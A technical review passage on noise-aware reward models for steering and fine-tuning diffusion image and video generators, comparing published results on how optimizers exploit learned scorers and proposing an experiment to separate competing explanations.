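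The reward model uses the first 12 transformer blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and takes image and text features from blocks 4, 8 and 12. It adjusts these features for the noise level, then uses four learned query vectors to gather information from them, which a small network turns into one reward. Average accuracy was 71.5% with light fine-tuning of the diffusion blocks and 70.3% with the blocks frozen, so most of the ability to judge images was evidently already present in the diffusion features.

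### Accuracy on finished images

Liu and colleagues compared DiNa-LRM with other reward models by the share of pairs on which each agreed with the human choice. MPS and HPSv2 are CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences. UnifiedReward and HPSv3 use much larger vision-language models with 7 billion parameters. The columns are four collections of human choices, and the figures are percentages:

| Reward model | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
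|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| MPS | 66.4 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.8 | 83.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| LRM on SDXL | 60.4 | 71.2 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | 61.8 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 69.0 | 72.5 |

DiNa-LRM's lead over the CLIP-based models comes from HPDv3, the collection that also supplied its training pairs. On the other three collections, MPS averages 72.6%, compared with 70.3% for DiNa-LRM at one noise level and 71.7% at three. DiNa-LRM's improvement over LRM is much clearer. A version of DiNa-LRM built on SDXL averaged 71.6%, so the improvement can't be due to the newer diffusion model, although it might be due to differences in training data.

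DiNa-LRM judges a finished image by adding noise to its latent, normally at t = 0.4. Accuracy was highest for t between 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because the diffusion features carry the most information about content in that range, and fell for nearly clean latents. The three-level version makes noisy copies at t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the reward head combines the features of all three into one score. Using three levels helped only with the noise-dependent variance. With a fixed variance, average accuracy fell slightly, from 70.7% to 70.4%.

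Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of training on noise directly, keeping the architecture, data and fixed variance the same. Training only on clean latents gave an average accuracy of 64.9%, while training on uniformly drawn noise levels gave 70.7%. The two versions scored almost the same on HPDv3 (74.4% and 75.1%), but on HPDv2 the clean-trained version scored 59.2% and the noise-trained version 78.7%. If the clean-trained version was tested at their default of t = 0.4, it was at a disadvantage, but its good result on HPDv3 suggests that this didn't matter much. Training on noise seems to have kept the model from relying on details specific to its training collection. The accuracy figures don't show whether it also improved the gradients.

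Liu and colleagues used those gradients to fine-tune the diffusion model rather than to steer individual samples. They took the predicted clean latent from one of the last sampling steps, added fresh noise at t = 0.4 and scored the result. Over 150 training steps, the held-out PickScore (another CLIP-based preference model) rose with the reward, although the diffusion model did exploit DiNa-LRM in much longer runs. DiNa-LRM never scored the very noisy latents from early in sampling, which are the hard case for guidance.

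### Joining a reward model to a diffusion model

StitchVM, the method in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, reuses a trained reward model, so it needs no human preference labels. It replaces that model's first layers with those of a frozen diffusion model. For HPSv3, the first five blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium replace the first two blocks of the vision encoder.

The two networks have to be joined where they represent images in similar ways. To find such a place, StitchVM passes a clean image through the reward model and a noisy latent of the same image through the diffusion model. For every candidate pair of layers, it fits the linear map W that minimizes

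E‖W·u(z_t) − h(z_0)‖²

where u(z_t) are the diffusion features of the noisy latent and h(z_0) the reward model's features of the clean image. The best W has an exact formula, so the search takes less than an hour. It covers only the reward model's early layers, because joining CLIP at later ones reduced its ability to match images and captions from about 49% to below 5%, and further training did not repair the damage.

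StitchVM then trains the connecting layer and the rest of the reward model on unlabelled images. It adds noise to each image's latent and asks the combined network for the reward that the original model gives the clean image:

E[(V(z_t) − r(z_0))²]

The whole procedure takes about 10 GPU-hours for a CLIP model at 512×512 pixels.

### Why the scorer learns a mean reward

Because the loss is a squared error, the network learns the average reward of the clean images that could lie behind z_t. The exact value function for guidance strength λ also depends on how much those rewards vary:

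V_t(z_t) = λ·E[r | z_t] + (λ²/2)·Var[r | z_t] + smaller terms for small λ

Suppose one noisy latent always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have a mean reward of 1, so StitchVM scores them equally. Their exact values at λ = 5 are 5 and 9.3, because strong guidance should favour the latent that might lead to a reward of 2. StitchVM uses the mean because training on it was more stable.

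In practice, StitchVM doesn't quite learn the mean reward either. For CLIP and HPSv2, the training loss compares image features, including the image embedding that the scorer multiplies with the caption embedding. Both embeddings have length 1, and the unit vector closest on average to a set of unit vectors is their mean, rescaled to length 1. The resulting score is the mean score divided by the length of the mean embedding. If z_t could come from two equally likely images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5, that length is 0.87, and the score is about 15% too high. For HPSv3, the loss compares the visual features that enter the language model, so a nonlinear network scores an average of features, much as predicted-image guidance scores an average of images.

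Kim also points out that StitchVM's training images differ from those the sampler might produce. StitchVM trains on photographs and generated images from two fixed collections, and its diffusion layers receive an empty prompt, while the sampler draws from the diffusion model with a specific prompt. At low noise this hardly matters, because the latent shows which image lies behind it. At high noise, StitchVM predicts the average reward over its training collections, but guidance requires the average over the images the sampler might produce. Kim proves that the mismatch between these two sets of possible images can only grow with the noise level, from zero for a clean latent to the full KL divergence between the two distributions for pure noise.

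### How much survives the noise

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* tested the scorers at several noise levels. At level 0.9, the input is 0.9 parts noise and 0.1 parts image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, either in choosing the image that people preferred (HPDv2) or in finding an image's caption in MS-COCO. The "Clean" column is the original reward model's accuracy on finished images:

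| Scorer | Test | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 with StitchVM | HPDv2 | 85.45 | 84.88 | 84.45 | 80.91 | 75.73 |
| HPSv2 with StitchVM | HPDv2 | 83.28 | 81.87 | 80.92 | 78.90 | 74.68 |
| DiNa-LRM | HPDv2 | not given | 81.41 | 80.69 | 78.16 | 65.18 |
| CLIP with StitchVM | Captions | 57.90 | 56.22 | 52.50 | 32.52 | 3.68 |
| CLIP without diffusion layers | Captions | 57.90 | 38.91 | 21.14 | 2.78 | 0.08 |
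| NoisyCLIP, retrained | Captions | not given | 45.16 | 32.71 | 6.14 | 2.11 |

At noise 0.5, HPSv3 loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Even at 0.9, it keeps almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. CLIP does far worse at that level, probably because picking one caption from thousands requires recognising what is in the picture, whereas choosing between two images may depend on colour and layout. The same network can therefore provide useful guidance about general quality at a noise level where it provides little about content.

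The version of CLIP without diffusion layers receives the noisy latent directly, and its performance collapsed despite training for three times as many epochs. This shows that the ability to interpret noisy latents comes mostly from the borrowed diffusion layers.

### Steering with the stitched scorer

In the same paper, StitchVM and predicted-image guidance steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large with prompts from DrawBench, a standard test set. The steering reward was CLIP, HPSv2 or an aesthetic predictor, which rates how attractive a picture is. ImageReward took no part in the steering. Each cell gives the results without guidance, with predicted-image guidance and with StitchVM, in that order:

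| Steering reward | Model | Score on the steering reward | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Medium | 28.86 / 33.01 / 33.12 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.68 |
| CLIP | Large | 29.07 / 32.55 / 32.95 | 1.07 / 0.72 / 1.05 |
| Aesthetic | Medium | 5.31 / 5.73 / 5.87 | 0.95 / 0.82 / 0.98 |
| Aesthetic | Large | 5.44 / 5.71 / 5.76 | 1.07 / 0.91 / 1.02 |
| HPSv2 | Medium | 0.283 / 0.335 / 0.348 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 1.22 |
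| HPSv2 | Large | 0.294 / 0.344 / 0.356 | 1.07 / 1.01 / 1.20 |

The CLIP results on the Medium model are the most informative because both methods reached almost the same CLIP score. ImageReward fell by 0.45 with predicted-image guidance and by 0.27 with the noise-aware scorer. Both methods exploited CLIP, but training on noise made the drop in ImageReward about 40% smaller. On the Large model, the noise-aware scorer reached a higher CLIP score with almost no drop in ImageReward.

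With HPSv2, the noise-aware scorer raised ImageReward substantially. This is weaker evidence of better images than it looks, because HPSv2 and ImageReward both learned from human preferences and may share some biases. Results on PickScore, a third preference model, were mixed. On the Large model, predicted-image guidance scored higher, at 23.31 against 23.13.

Because the gradients differ in size, the paper tried guidance strengths from 0.01 to 0.5 for predicted-image guidance and from 0.5 to 7 for StitchVM, according to its appendix. For each method, it reported the strength with the highest average over the metrics, including the held-out scores. ImageReward therefore influenced the tuning even though it wasn't used for guidance.

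If this was a plain average, it also favoured strong CLIP guidance, because CLIP scores are around 30 and ImageReward scores are around 1. On the Medium model, predicted-image guidance gained 4.15 points of CLIP score and lost only about 2 points on the four other metrics combined. Weaker guidance might have done less harm. Plotting ImageReward against CLIP score for every strength would have compared the two methods more fairly.

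The unguided images also appear to come from the diffusion model's ordinary deterministic sampler, while the guided runs used one that adds random noise at each step. The change of sampler could explain some of the fall in ImageReward, but not the difference between the two guided methods.

### Kim's repeat of the comparison

Kim repeated the test with the official StitchVM code, 200 DrawBench prompts and three random seeds. Kim also used GenEval, which checks whether images contain the objects and arrangements that its prompts ask for. The cells follow the same order as before:

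| Steering reward | Model | Score on the steering reward | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Medium | 28.80 / 34.27 / 34.42 | 0.987 / 0.622 / 0.688 | 0.694 / 0.633 / 0.625 |
| CLIP | Large | 28.61 / 32.13 / 32.43 | 1.065 / 0.982 / 0.983 | 0.721 / 0.713 / 0.724 |
| Aesthetic | Medium | 5.347 / 5.877 / 5.968 | 0.987 / 0.944 / 0.801 | 0.694 / 0.662 / 0.644 |
| Aesthetic | Large | 5.461 / 5.835 / 5.807 | 1.065 / 1.067 / 0.992 | 0.721 / 0.708 / 0.691 |
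| HPSv2 | Medium | 0.286 / 0.361 / 0.366 | 0.987 / 1.130 / 1.302 | 0.694 / 0.711 / 0.647 |
| HPSv2 | Large | 0.294 / 0.349 / 0.360 | 1.065 / 1.111 / 1.248 | 0.721 / 0.715 / 0.662 |

With CLIP on the Medium model, ImageReward fell again, but the noise-aware scorer's advantage shrank from 0.18 to 0.07. That advantage vanished on the Large model, where it had been largest. Predicted-image guidance reached a lower CLIP score there than in the original test, so weaker steering may have limited the damage to its images. With the aesthetic reward, the noise-aware scorer did more damage than predicted-image guidance on both models.

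The HPSv2 rows show why one held-out score isn't enough. Steering with the noise-aware scorer gave the highest score in the table on ImageReward, another preference model, but GenEval fell clearly below its unguided level on both models, meaning the images depicted the requested objects less reliably.

Kim's own method, VaLoP, shows that the harm also depends on how the sampler uses the scorer. It keeps StitchVM's network but applies it to a cleaner latent. From noise level t, VaLoP takes one provisional sampling step to s = 0.6t, scores the latent there and carries the gradient g_s back to the current latent:

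(s/t)·g_s + (1 − s/t)·Jᵀ·g_s

J is the denoiser's Jacobian, which weakens changes that plausible images don't contain. At s = t the formula gives ordinary StitchVM guidance, and at s = 0 it gives predicted-image guidance, provided the scorer matches the original reward on clean latents.

With CLIP as the reward on the Medium model, VaLoP scored higher than StitchVM on both CLIP score (35.98 against 34.42) and ImageReward (0.942 against 0.688). Its GenEval score rose to 0.725, above the unguided model's 0.694. Both methods used the same scorer, so much of the damage under ordinary StitchVM guidance must have come from using it at the wrong noise level or without the Jacobian. In a separate test with HPSv2 and one random seed, the steering score was 0.358 without the cleaner latent or the Jacobian, 0.365 with the cleaner latent alone and 0.382 with both. Most of the gain depended on the Jacobian,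 which the simplest use of a noise-aware scorer leaves out.

### Training on the sampler's own latents

Training the scorer on sampling runs removes the mismatch between StitchVM's training images and the sampler's output. Liang and colleagues do this while fine-tuning a diffusion model by reinforcement learning. They take a copy of the diffusion model, add a small network that outputs a single number, and train the copy to predict the final reward from the noisy latents that the sampler visits. Unlike StitchVM's diffusion layers, the copy also receives the prompt. The loss is again a squared error, so this scorer also learns a mean reward.

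With HPSv2.1 as the reward, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with this scorer reached 0.391, compared with 0.332 to 0.361 for scorers that used reconstructed images in pixels. Those scorers also took about three times as long to compute their predictions. Liang and colleagues also use the scorer's gradient to steer sampling after training, and report further gains. But steering moves the latents away from those the unguided sampler produces, so even a scorer trained on the sampler's own runs can be scoring latents unlike its training data.

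## Whether a scorer trained off the optimizer's distribution is exploited sooner

According to many papers on diffusion models, scorers are exploited because of missing training data, so their scores stop tracking quality once the optimizer reaches images unlike those they were trained on. If so, a scorer whose training covered fewer of the states the optimizer visits should fail sooner. This is plausible, but testing it requires a definition of "sooner".

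Counting optimization steps is unfair, because a scorer with longer gradients moves the image further in each step. Comparing two scorers at equal score works only if they share a scale, and separately trained reward models generally don't. Distance from the unguided model works for any pair. If each guided step shifts the mean of the sampler's Gaussian by δ_t and leaves its covariance Σ_t unchanged, the KL divergence between guided and unguided sampling runs is

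½ · (sum over t of E[δ_tᵀ·Σ_t⁻¹·δ_t])

The KL divergence between the finished images can't exceed this. A fair test would therefore compare two scorers that differ only in their training images, by steering equally far with each and finding the distance at which held-out quality starts to fall.

### Noise mismatch and selection mismatch

A scorer's training images can differ from the sampler's states in two ways. The first is noise mismatch, which occurs when a scorer trained on clean images receives noisy ones. The second is selection mismatch, which occurs because steering moves the sampler toward high-scoring states, and these states are rare in the training data whether or not that data contains noise.

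Training a scorer on noisy inputs corrects only the noise mismatch. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* justifies using noised real images instead of the sampler's own states by noting that both lead to the same optimum if the diffusion model is exact. This holds for the unguided sampler, but a guided sampler visits states in proportion to p(x_t)·exp(V_t(x_t)), so high-value states appear far more often than they did in training.

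Suppose clean images vary along one direction with variance 1, the reward is the position along that direction, and λ = 3. Exact guidance then shifts the average image by 3 standard deviations, and only 0.13% of the training images lie further out. At step 500 of the standard linear schedule, the noisy image keeps only 28% of the original contrast, so the shift shrinks to 0.84 standard deviations and 20% of the noisy training images lie further out. In this example, selection mismatch is greatest at the clean end of the schedule, while noise mismatch is greatest at the noisy end.

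The two mismatches should also cause different failures. Noise mismatch should do harm from the first guided step, even at a low guidance scale, and should vanish when the scorer rates finished images. It often makes gradients uninformative, in which case the score doesn't rise and the scorer isn't exploited. Selection mismatch should be negligible at first and grow as guidance moves images further from what the unguided model would produce. It should affect finished images too, and only training the scorer on data that resembles the steered images should delay it.

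### A video generator and a frozen reward model

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of selection mismatch. They fine-tuned the text-to-video model Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B against a reward model that reads noisy latents. In this reward model, a small head trained on pairs of better and worse videos computes a score from features in the eighth block of the generator's own network. Since the reward model handles noisy latents, noise mismatch is an unlikely cause of its failure.

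Su and colleagues froze the head and optimized the generator against it. Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos with substantial motion, and the last two columns give the reward model's average scores for real and generated latents at one noise level:

| Updates | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Score, real | Score, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
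| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

The fall in dynamic degree means that the number of moving videos dropped from 49 to 20 out of 72 test videos. This run included an anchor, an extra loss that kept training the generator on real videos. Without the anchor, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid-like artifacts by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100.

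Su and colleagues conclude that the generator left the region where the reward model had training data. In the reward model's feature space, only 1.3% of the nearest neighbours of real and generated samples came from the other group. This fits selection mismatch, but the table also shows that the original generator's latents scored higher than real ones before any optimization. Part of the problem may therefore be that the reward model was biased toward the generator's latents from the start.

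The reward model takes its features from the generator's layers, which fine-tuning changes, so an update can also raise the score by altering those features without improving the video. The scores of real latents hardly changed, which suggests that this effect was small in the anchored run. It may have been larger without the anchor.

The timing is also uncertain. Another comparison in the same paper gives the fixed reward a dynamic degree of 67.06 and an imaging quality of 60.01 at update 500, so the loss there appears in image quality, not in motion. A plot of the anchored run shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates.

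Su and colleagues studied fine-tuning, where each update changes the generator for all later videos, so drift can build up over hundreds of updates. Guidance leaves the diffusion model unchanged and starts again with every image, and each denoising step pulls the image back toward ordinary ones. We therefore can't infer much about how strong guidance can safely be from the number of fine-tuning updates before a collapse.

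### Retraining the reward model along the way

If missing coverage is the problem, retraining the reward model on the generator's current output should help. CORE does this by alternating ten updates of the reward head with one update of the generator. The head's loss is

softplus(ℓ(x̂_t) − ℓ(x_t⁺)) + 0.5·softplus(ℓ(x_t⁻) − ℓ(x_t⁺))

where ℓ is the score before conversion to a 0–1 scale, x̂_t is a generated latent, and x_t⁺ and x_t⁻ come from good and poor real videos. The first term teaches the head to rank the generated video below the good one. The second makes it keep ranking real videos by quality, since otherwise it could succeed just by detecting which videos are generated.

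Retraining alone did not prevent exploitation. When the generator had to reach a fixed target score, dynamic degree rose to 89.67 by update 300 but fell to 19.44 by update 750. At a higher learning rate, it fell from 83.72 to 16.67 within 100 updates. The videos had become almost static, which raised their scores for consistency between frames.

CORE therefore also changes the generator's goal. The fixed target was 0.9, but the retrained head gave real and generated latents about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the pressure never stopped. In CORE, a generated latent only has to match the score of a real video for the same prompt:

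max(0, ℓ(x_t⁺) − ℓ(x̂_t))

This loss was zero on 44% of the generator's updates. After 100 updates from the same starting point, dynamic degree was 69.44 with the relative target and 56.94 with the fixed one. Another term, which pulls the generated video's features toward the real video's, added 12 to 15 points.

CORE's stability thus comes partly from weaker optimization and partly from imitating real videos, and the experiment can't show how much the better coverage contributed. The final model reached a dynamic degree of 86.72, but its imaging quality was 64.40, still below the original generator's 67.91.

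Su and colleagues also built reward models on different blocks of the generator and counted the updates before dynamic degree fell below 30:

| Block | Updates before the fall | Correlation with imaging quality | Accuracy on held-out preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

These reward models probably had the same training videos. If so, coverage can't explain why one lasted almost three times as long as another. The order of how long they lasted matches the order of the correlation between reward and imaging quality, but four models are too few to establish a rule. Training the reward at two noise levels at once took 2.3 times as long and gave no significant gain in resistance to exploitation.

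Liang and colleagues found exploitation even though they train their scorer on the noisy latents that the sampler visits. The exploitation appeared very early when the reward was GenEval, which checks for requested objects. The model drew the right objects but simplified the composition and left out the background. More training data for the scorer would not fix this, because GenEval doesn't measure backgrounds. Liang and colleagues instead optimize several rewards together.

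### Exploitation on finished images

Some methods optimize the score of the finished image, which rules out noise mismatch. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) runs the whole sampler, scores the result and adjusts the sampler's random noise to raise that score. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 animal prompts and an aesthetic predictor as the scorer.

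DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.367 to 9.044, but GPT-4o, a vision-language model used as the judge, picked DNO's image over the original for only 42.22% of the prompts (19 of 45). Forty-five prompts are too few to show that the images got worse, but they did not improve as much as the score suggests. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary samples raised the score only to 6.111 but won the same comparison on 55.55% of the prompts.

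DNO already penalizes improbable noise in order to keep the images ordinary. Zhai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because noises that are close together can lead to very different images. Their proof uses a toy sampler with a single number in place of an image:

x_{t−1} = θ·x_t + ε_t, with |θ| > 1

If the noise ε_t has variance σ², the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting noises z_1 and z_2 after T steps is

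[θ^(2T)·(θ² − 1) / (2σ²·(θ^(2T) − 1))]·(z_1 − z_2)²

The factor in front can be made arbitrarily large by increasing θ, so no single limit on noise distance works for every sampler. For any given θ, though, closer noises produce closer outputs, and with many steps, θ = 1.1 and σ = 1, the factor is only about 0.1. The proof therefore shows only that a sampler could turn small differences in noise into large differences in output. The evidence about real samplers comes from the paper's pictures, in which tiny changes to the noise produce clearly different images.

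MIRA instead penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. People preferred its images to DNO's in 80.30% of comparisons, but its aesthetic score was only 5.646. Since MIRA gave up most of the gain in score, the result shows that milder optimization did less harm, but not which method does better at equal score.

Direct Trajectory Optimization, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, pushes even harder. It treats the noise prediction at every step as a free variable and adjusts all of them to raise the finished image's HPSv2 score. After each adjustment, it mixes the result with the diffusion model's own prediction ε′_t:

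ε̂_t = ε′_t + w_t·(ε_t − ε′_t)

The weight w_t is small early in sampling and 1 in the second half. Without this mixing, the HPSv2 score rose further but other metrics fell. With it, the results for Stable Diffusion 3 on 400 prompts were:

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 29.71 | 1.105 | 83.94 |
| Best of 10 images | 32.07 | 1.269 | 84.96 |
| Direct Trajectory Optimization | 43.78 | 1.289 | 85.36 |

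VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Zhang and colleagues see these figures as genuine improvement, and every held-out score did rise from its starting point. But compared with choosing the best of 10, the optimization added 11.7 points of HPSv2 and only 0.02 of ImageReward, so most of the extra HPSv2 gain looks like exploitation. PickScore rose more clearly, from 22.75 to 24.50, but it is a weaker check because it uses the same type of CLIP network as HPSv2, and the two may share that network's faults.

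### Overestimated rewards for rare molecules

In *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026) also found that rewards were overestimated during guidance, though for molecules rather than images. They steered a diffusion model toward molecules that should bind to a given protein, favouring unusual ones, for which the training data are sparse. A reward model trained on clean molecules scored the predicted clean molecule.

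Without further correction, the reward model's estimates were far from the true rewards, and many of the molecules were unlike drugs and hard to synthesize. The Stein correction takes hundreds of samples at once, moves their predicted clean versions toward molecules that are likely under the diffusion model, pushes them apart to preserve variety, and then adds the noise back. To count as a success, a molecule had to be novel, drug-like and reasonably easy to synthesize, and had to bind well in a docking simulation. The share of successes rose from 0.03% to 22.69% for the protein 5ht1b and from 0% to 9.17% for Jak2.

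The same reward model became useful once its inputs were more like ordinary molecules, which fits selection mismatch. But the correction also reduces the error in the predicted clean molecule, so part of the gain may come from a better estimate of the value function. A simpler version, close to adding noise and denoising again, reached 21.72% and 8.72%, so most of the benefit came from returning to plausible molecules rather than from pushing the samples apart.

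The image results are less clear. In a test of guidance toward class labels, the Stein correction raised accuracy from 48.2% to 54.0% but worsened FID from 89.5 to 105.4.

### Rival explanations

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, attribute exploitation to steep scorers. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, which again received only finished images, and measured the scorer's steepness as how much a small change to an image could lower its score. The steeper HPSv2 was around the generated images, the lower the held-out scores were, with a correlation of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. Steepness and quality may both have changed simply because training went on, so these correlations are weak evidence that steepness reduced quality.

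Their remedy is stronger evidence. They replace the reward with the lowest reward within a small distance ρ of the image:

min r(x + δ) ≈ r(x − ρ·∇r/‖∇r‖) ≈ r(x) − ρ·‖∇r‖, where the minimum covers all δ with ‖δ‖ < ρ

This flattened reward favours images that score well without sitting on a steep slope. (A linear scorer has the same slope everywhere, so flattening leaves its gradient unchanged.) Kim and Sim apply the same idea to small changes in the diffusion model's weights. On prompts from the HPD collection, they combined both kinds of flattening with AlignProp, a fine-tuning method:

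| Model | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the optimized score while PickScore fell. With flattening, all three scores rose, even with the same reward model and training data. Training-data coverage alone therefore doesn't determine how badly an optimizer exploits a scorer. But steepness and coverage may be connected, since a network could well be steeper where it had little training data. Flattening also helped much less on Stable Diffusion 3, where PickScore for another method, ReFL, rose only from 22.37 to 22.41.

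Dandapanthula and Boffi showed that a biased value estimate can also cause over-optimization, even with a flawless reward. This bias can't explain the results of DNO or Direct Trajectory Optimization, because neither method estimates a value function, but it remains a serious possibility for methods that score the predicted clean image.

The simplest explanation is that the optimization was too strong. *DeRaDiff* (2026) compares SDXL models fine-tuned with different penalties for moving away from the original model. It classes those with penalties of 250, 500 and 750 as severely, moderately and mildly exploited, and treats a model with a penalty of 2,000 as healthy. However, it measures exploitation by FID against the healthy model's images. A weaker penalty allows larger changes, so a model trained with one would tend to score worse on this measure even if its images had improved.

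A scorer may also be biased on images like those it was trained on. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPS-v2.1 rates smooth, glossy pictures higher than people do. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered its score for a glossy image. Optimizing a model against such a scorer can push it toward a single style, so its pictures lose variety even though each one still looks acceptable. Training the scorer on more images would help only if the accompanying human preference labels corrected this bias.

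### An experiment to separate the explanations

Liu and colleagues trained the same reward model with and without noise, but they compared only accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show which version is exploited sooner. Their results also suggest that training with noise does more than cover the states the sampler visits, because training at a single noise level of 0.7 produced about two thirds of the accuracy gain from training on the whole range of levels.

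The fine-tuning experiment also included a run against HPSv3, with the same code and settings. Held-out PickScore rose in that run too, so neither run had reached the point at which quality falls. Longer runs still could not isolate the effect of training on noise, because the two reward models also differ in architecture.

Existing comparisons of guidance have similar gaps. GLIDE's human raters never saw images guided by a CLIP model trained on clean images. StitchVM's held-out scores depended on the reward and the diffusion model. Ma and colleagues got a better FID with a classifier trained on clean images, but they also made several other changes.

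A better experiment would train four versions of one reward model, with the same architecture and the same number of human preferences. Two would be trained with noise and two without. In each pair, one version would be trained only on human preferences between ordinary images, and the other would have some of these replaced with human preferences between images from earlier guided runs. A fifth version, trained at a single noise level, would show how much noise helps apart from coverage.

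Each version would then guide the same frozen diffusion model to several distances from its unguided output. In one condition, the scorer would read the noisy latent. In another, the sampler would run to the end at each guided step so that the scorer could rate a finished image, and the gradient would pass back through all the remaining steps. This would take a lot of computation, but using a diffusion model that needs only a few steps would make it manageable.

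People would compare guided and unguided images for the same prompts without knowing which was which, and judge realism and caption match separately. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two win rates near 50%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 1,600 independent comparisons for each version at each distance. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
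|---|---|
| Noise mismatch | Training on noise delays the fall in quality when the scorer reads noisy latents, but not when it rates finished images |
| Selection mismatch | Training on guided images delays the fall in both conditions |
| Steep scorer | The fall comes earlier for steeper versions, even among those with the same coverage |
| Biased value estimate | An early fall also occurs with a reward that is a simple formula, such as how blue the image is |
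| Excess strength | Quality falls at the same distance for all versions |
| Wrong preference | The same fault, such as too much gloss, also appears when choosing the best of many unguided images |

More than one of these could be true, so the experimenters should also compare the versions at equal optimized score where their scales allow it, and measure steepness at every distance. If training on guided images delayed the fall only in versions that it also made less steep, coverage would probably work by reducing steepness.

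### Learned rewards outside image guidance

When a language model's reward model rates only finished answers, noise mismatch has no direct counterpart, but selection mismatch can still occur because optimization can produce answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues found that the larger reward model's score rose and then fell as they optimized a language model's answers against a smaller one, but they did not test whether training the smaller one on those answers would have delayed the fall.

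Su and colleagues consider distribution shift the common cause in both settings, but expect it to act faster in latents, for three reasons. Latents are continuous, so an optimizer can raise the score with small changes, while text changes by whole tokens. A reward model that takes latents as input has no decoder between it and the generator to filter those changes. The gradient also passes through only one denoising step.

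Because of these differences, the timing seen in video models may not apply to language models. The remedy may also differ. Su and colleagues argue that methods that retrain a language model's reward model during optimization need new preference labels or several rounds of training, which would be too slow for a video generator that can collapse within 100 updates.
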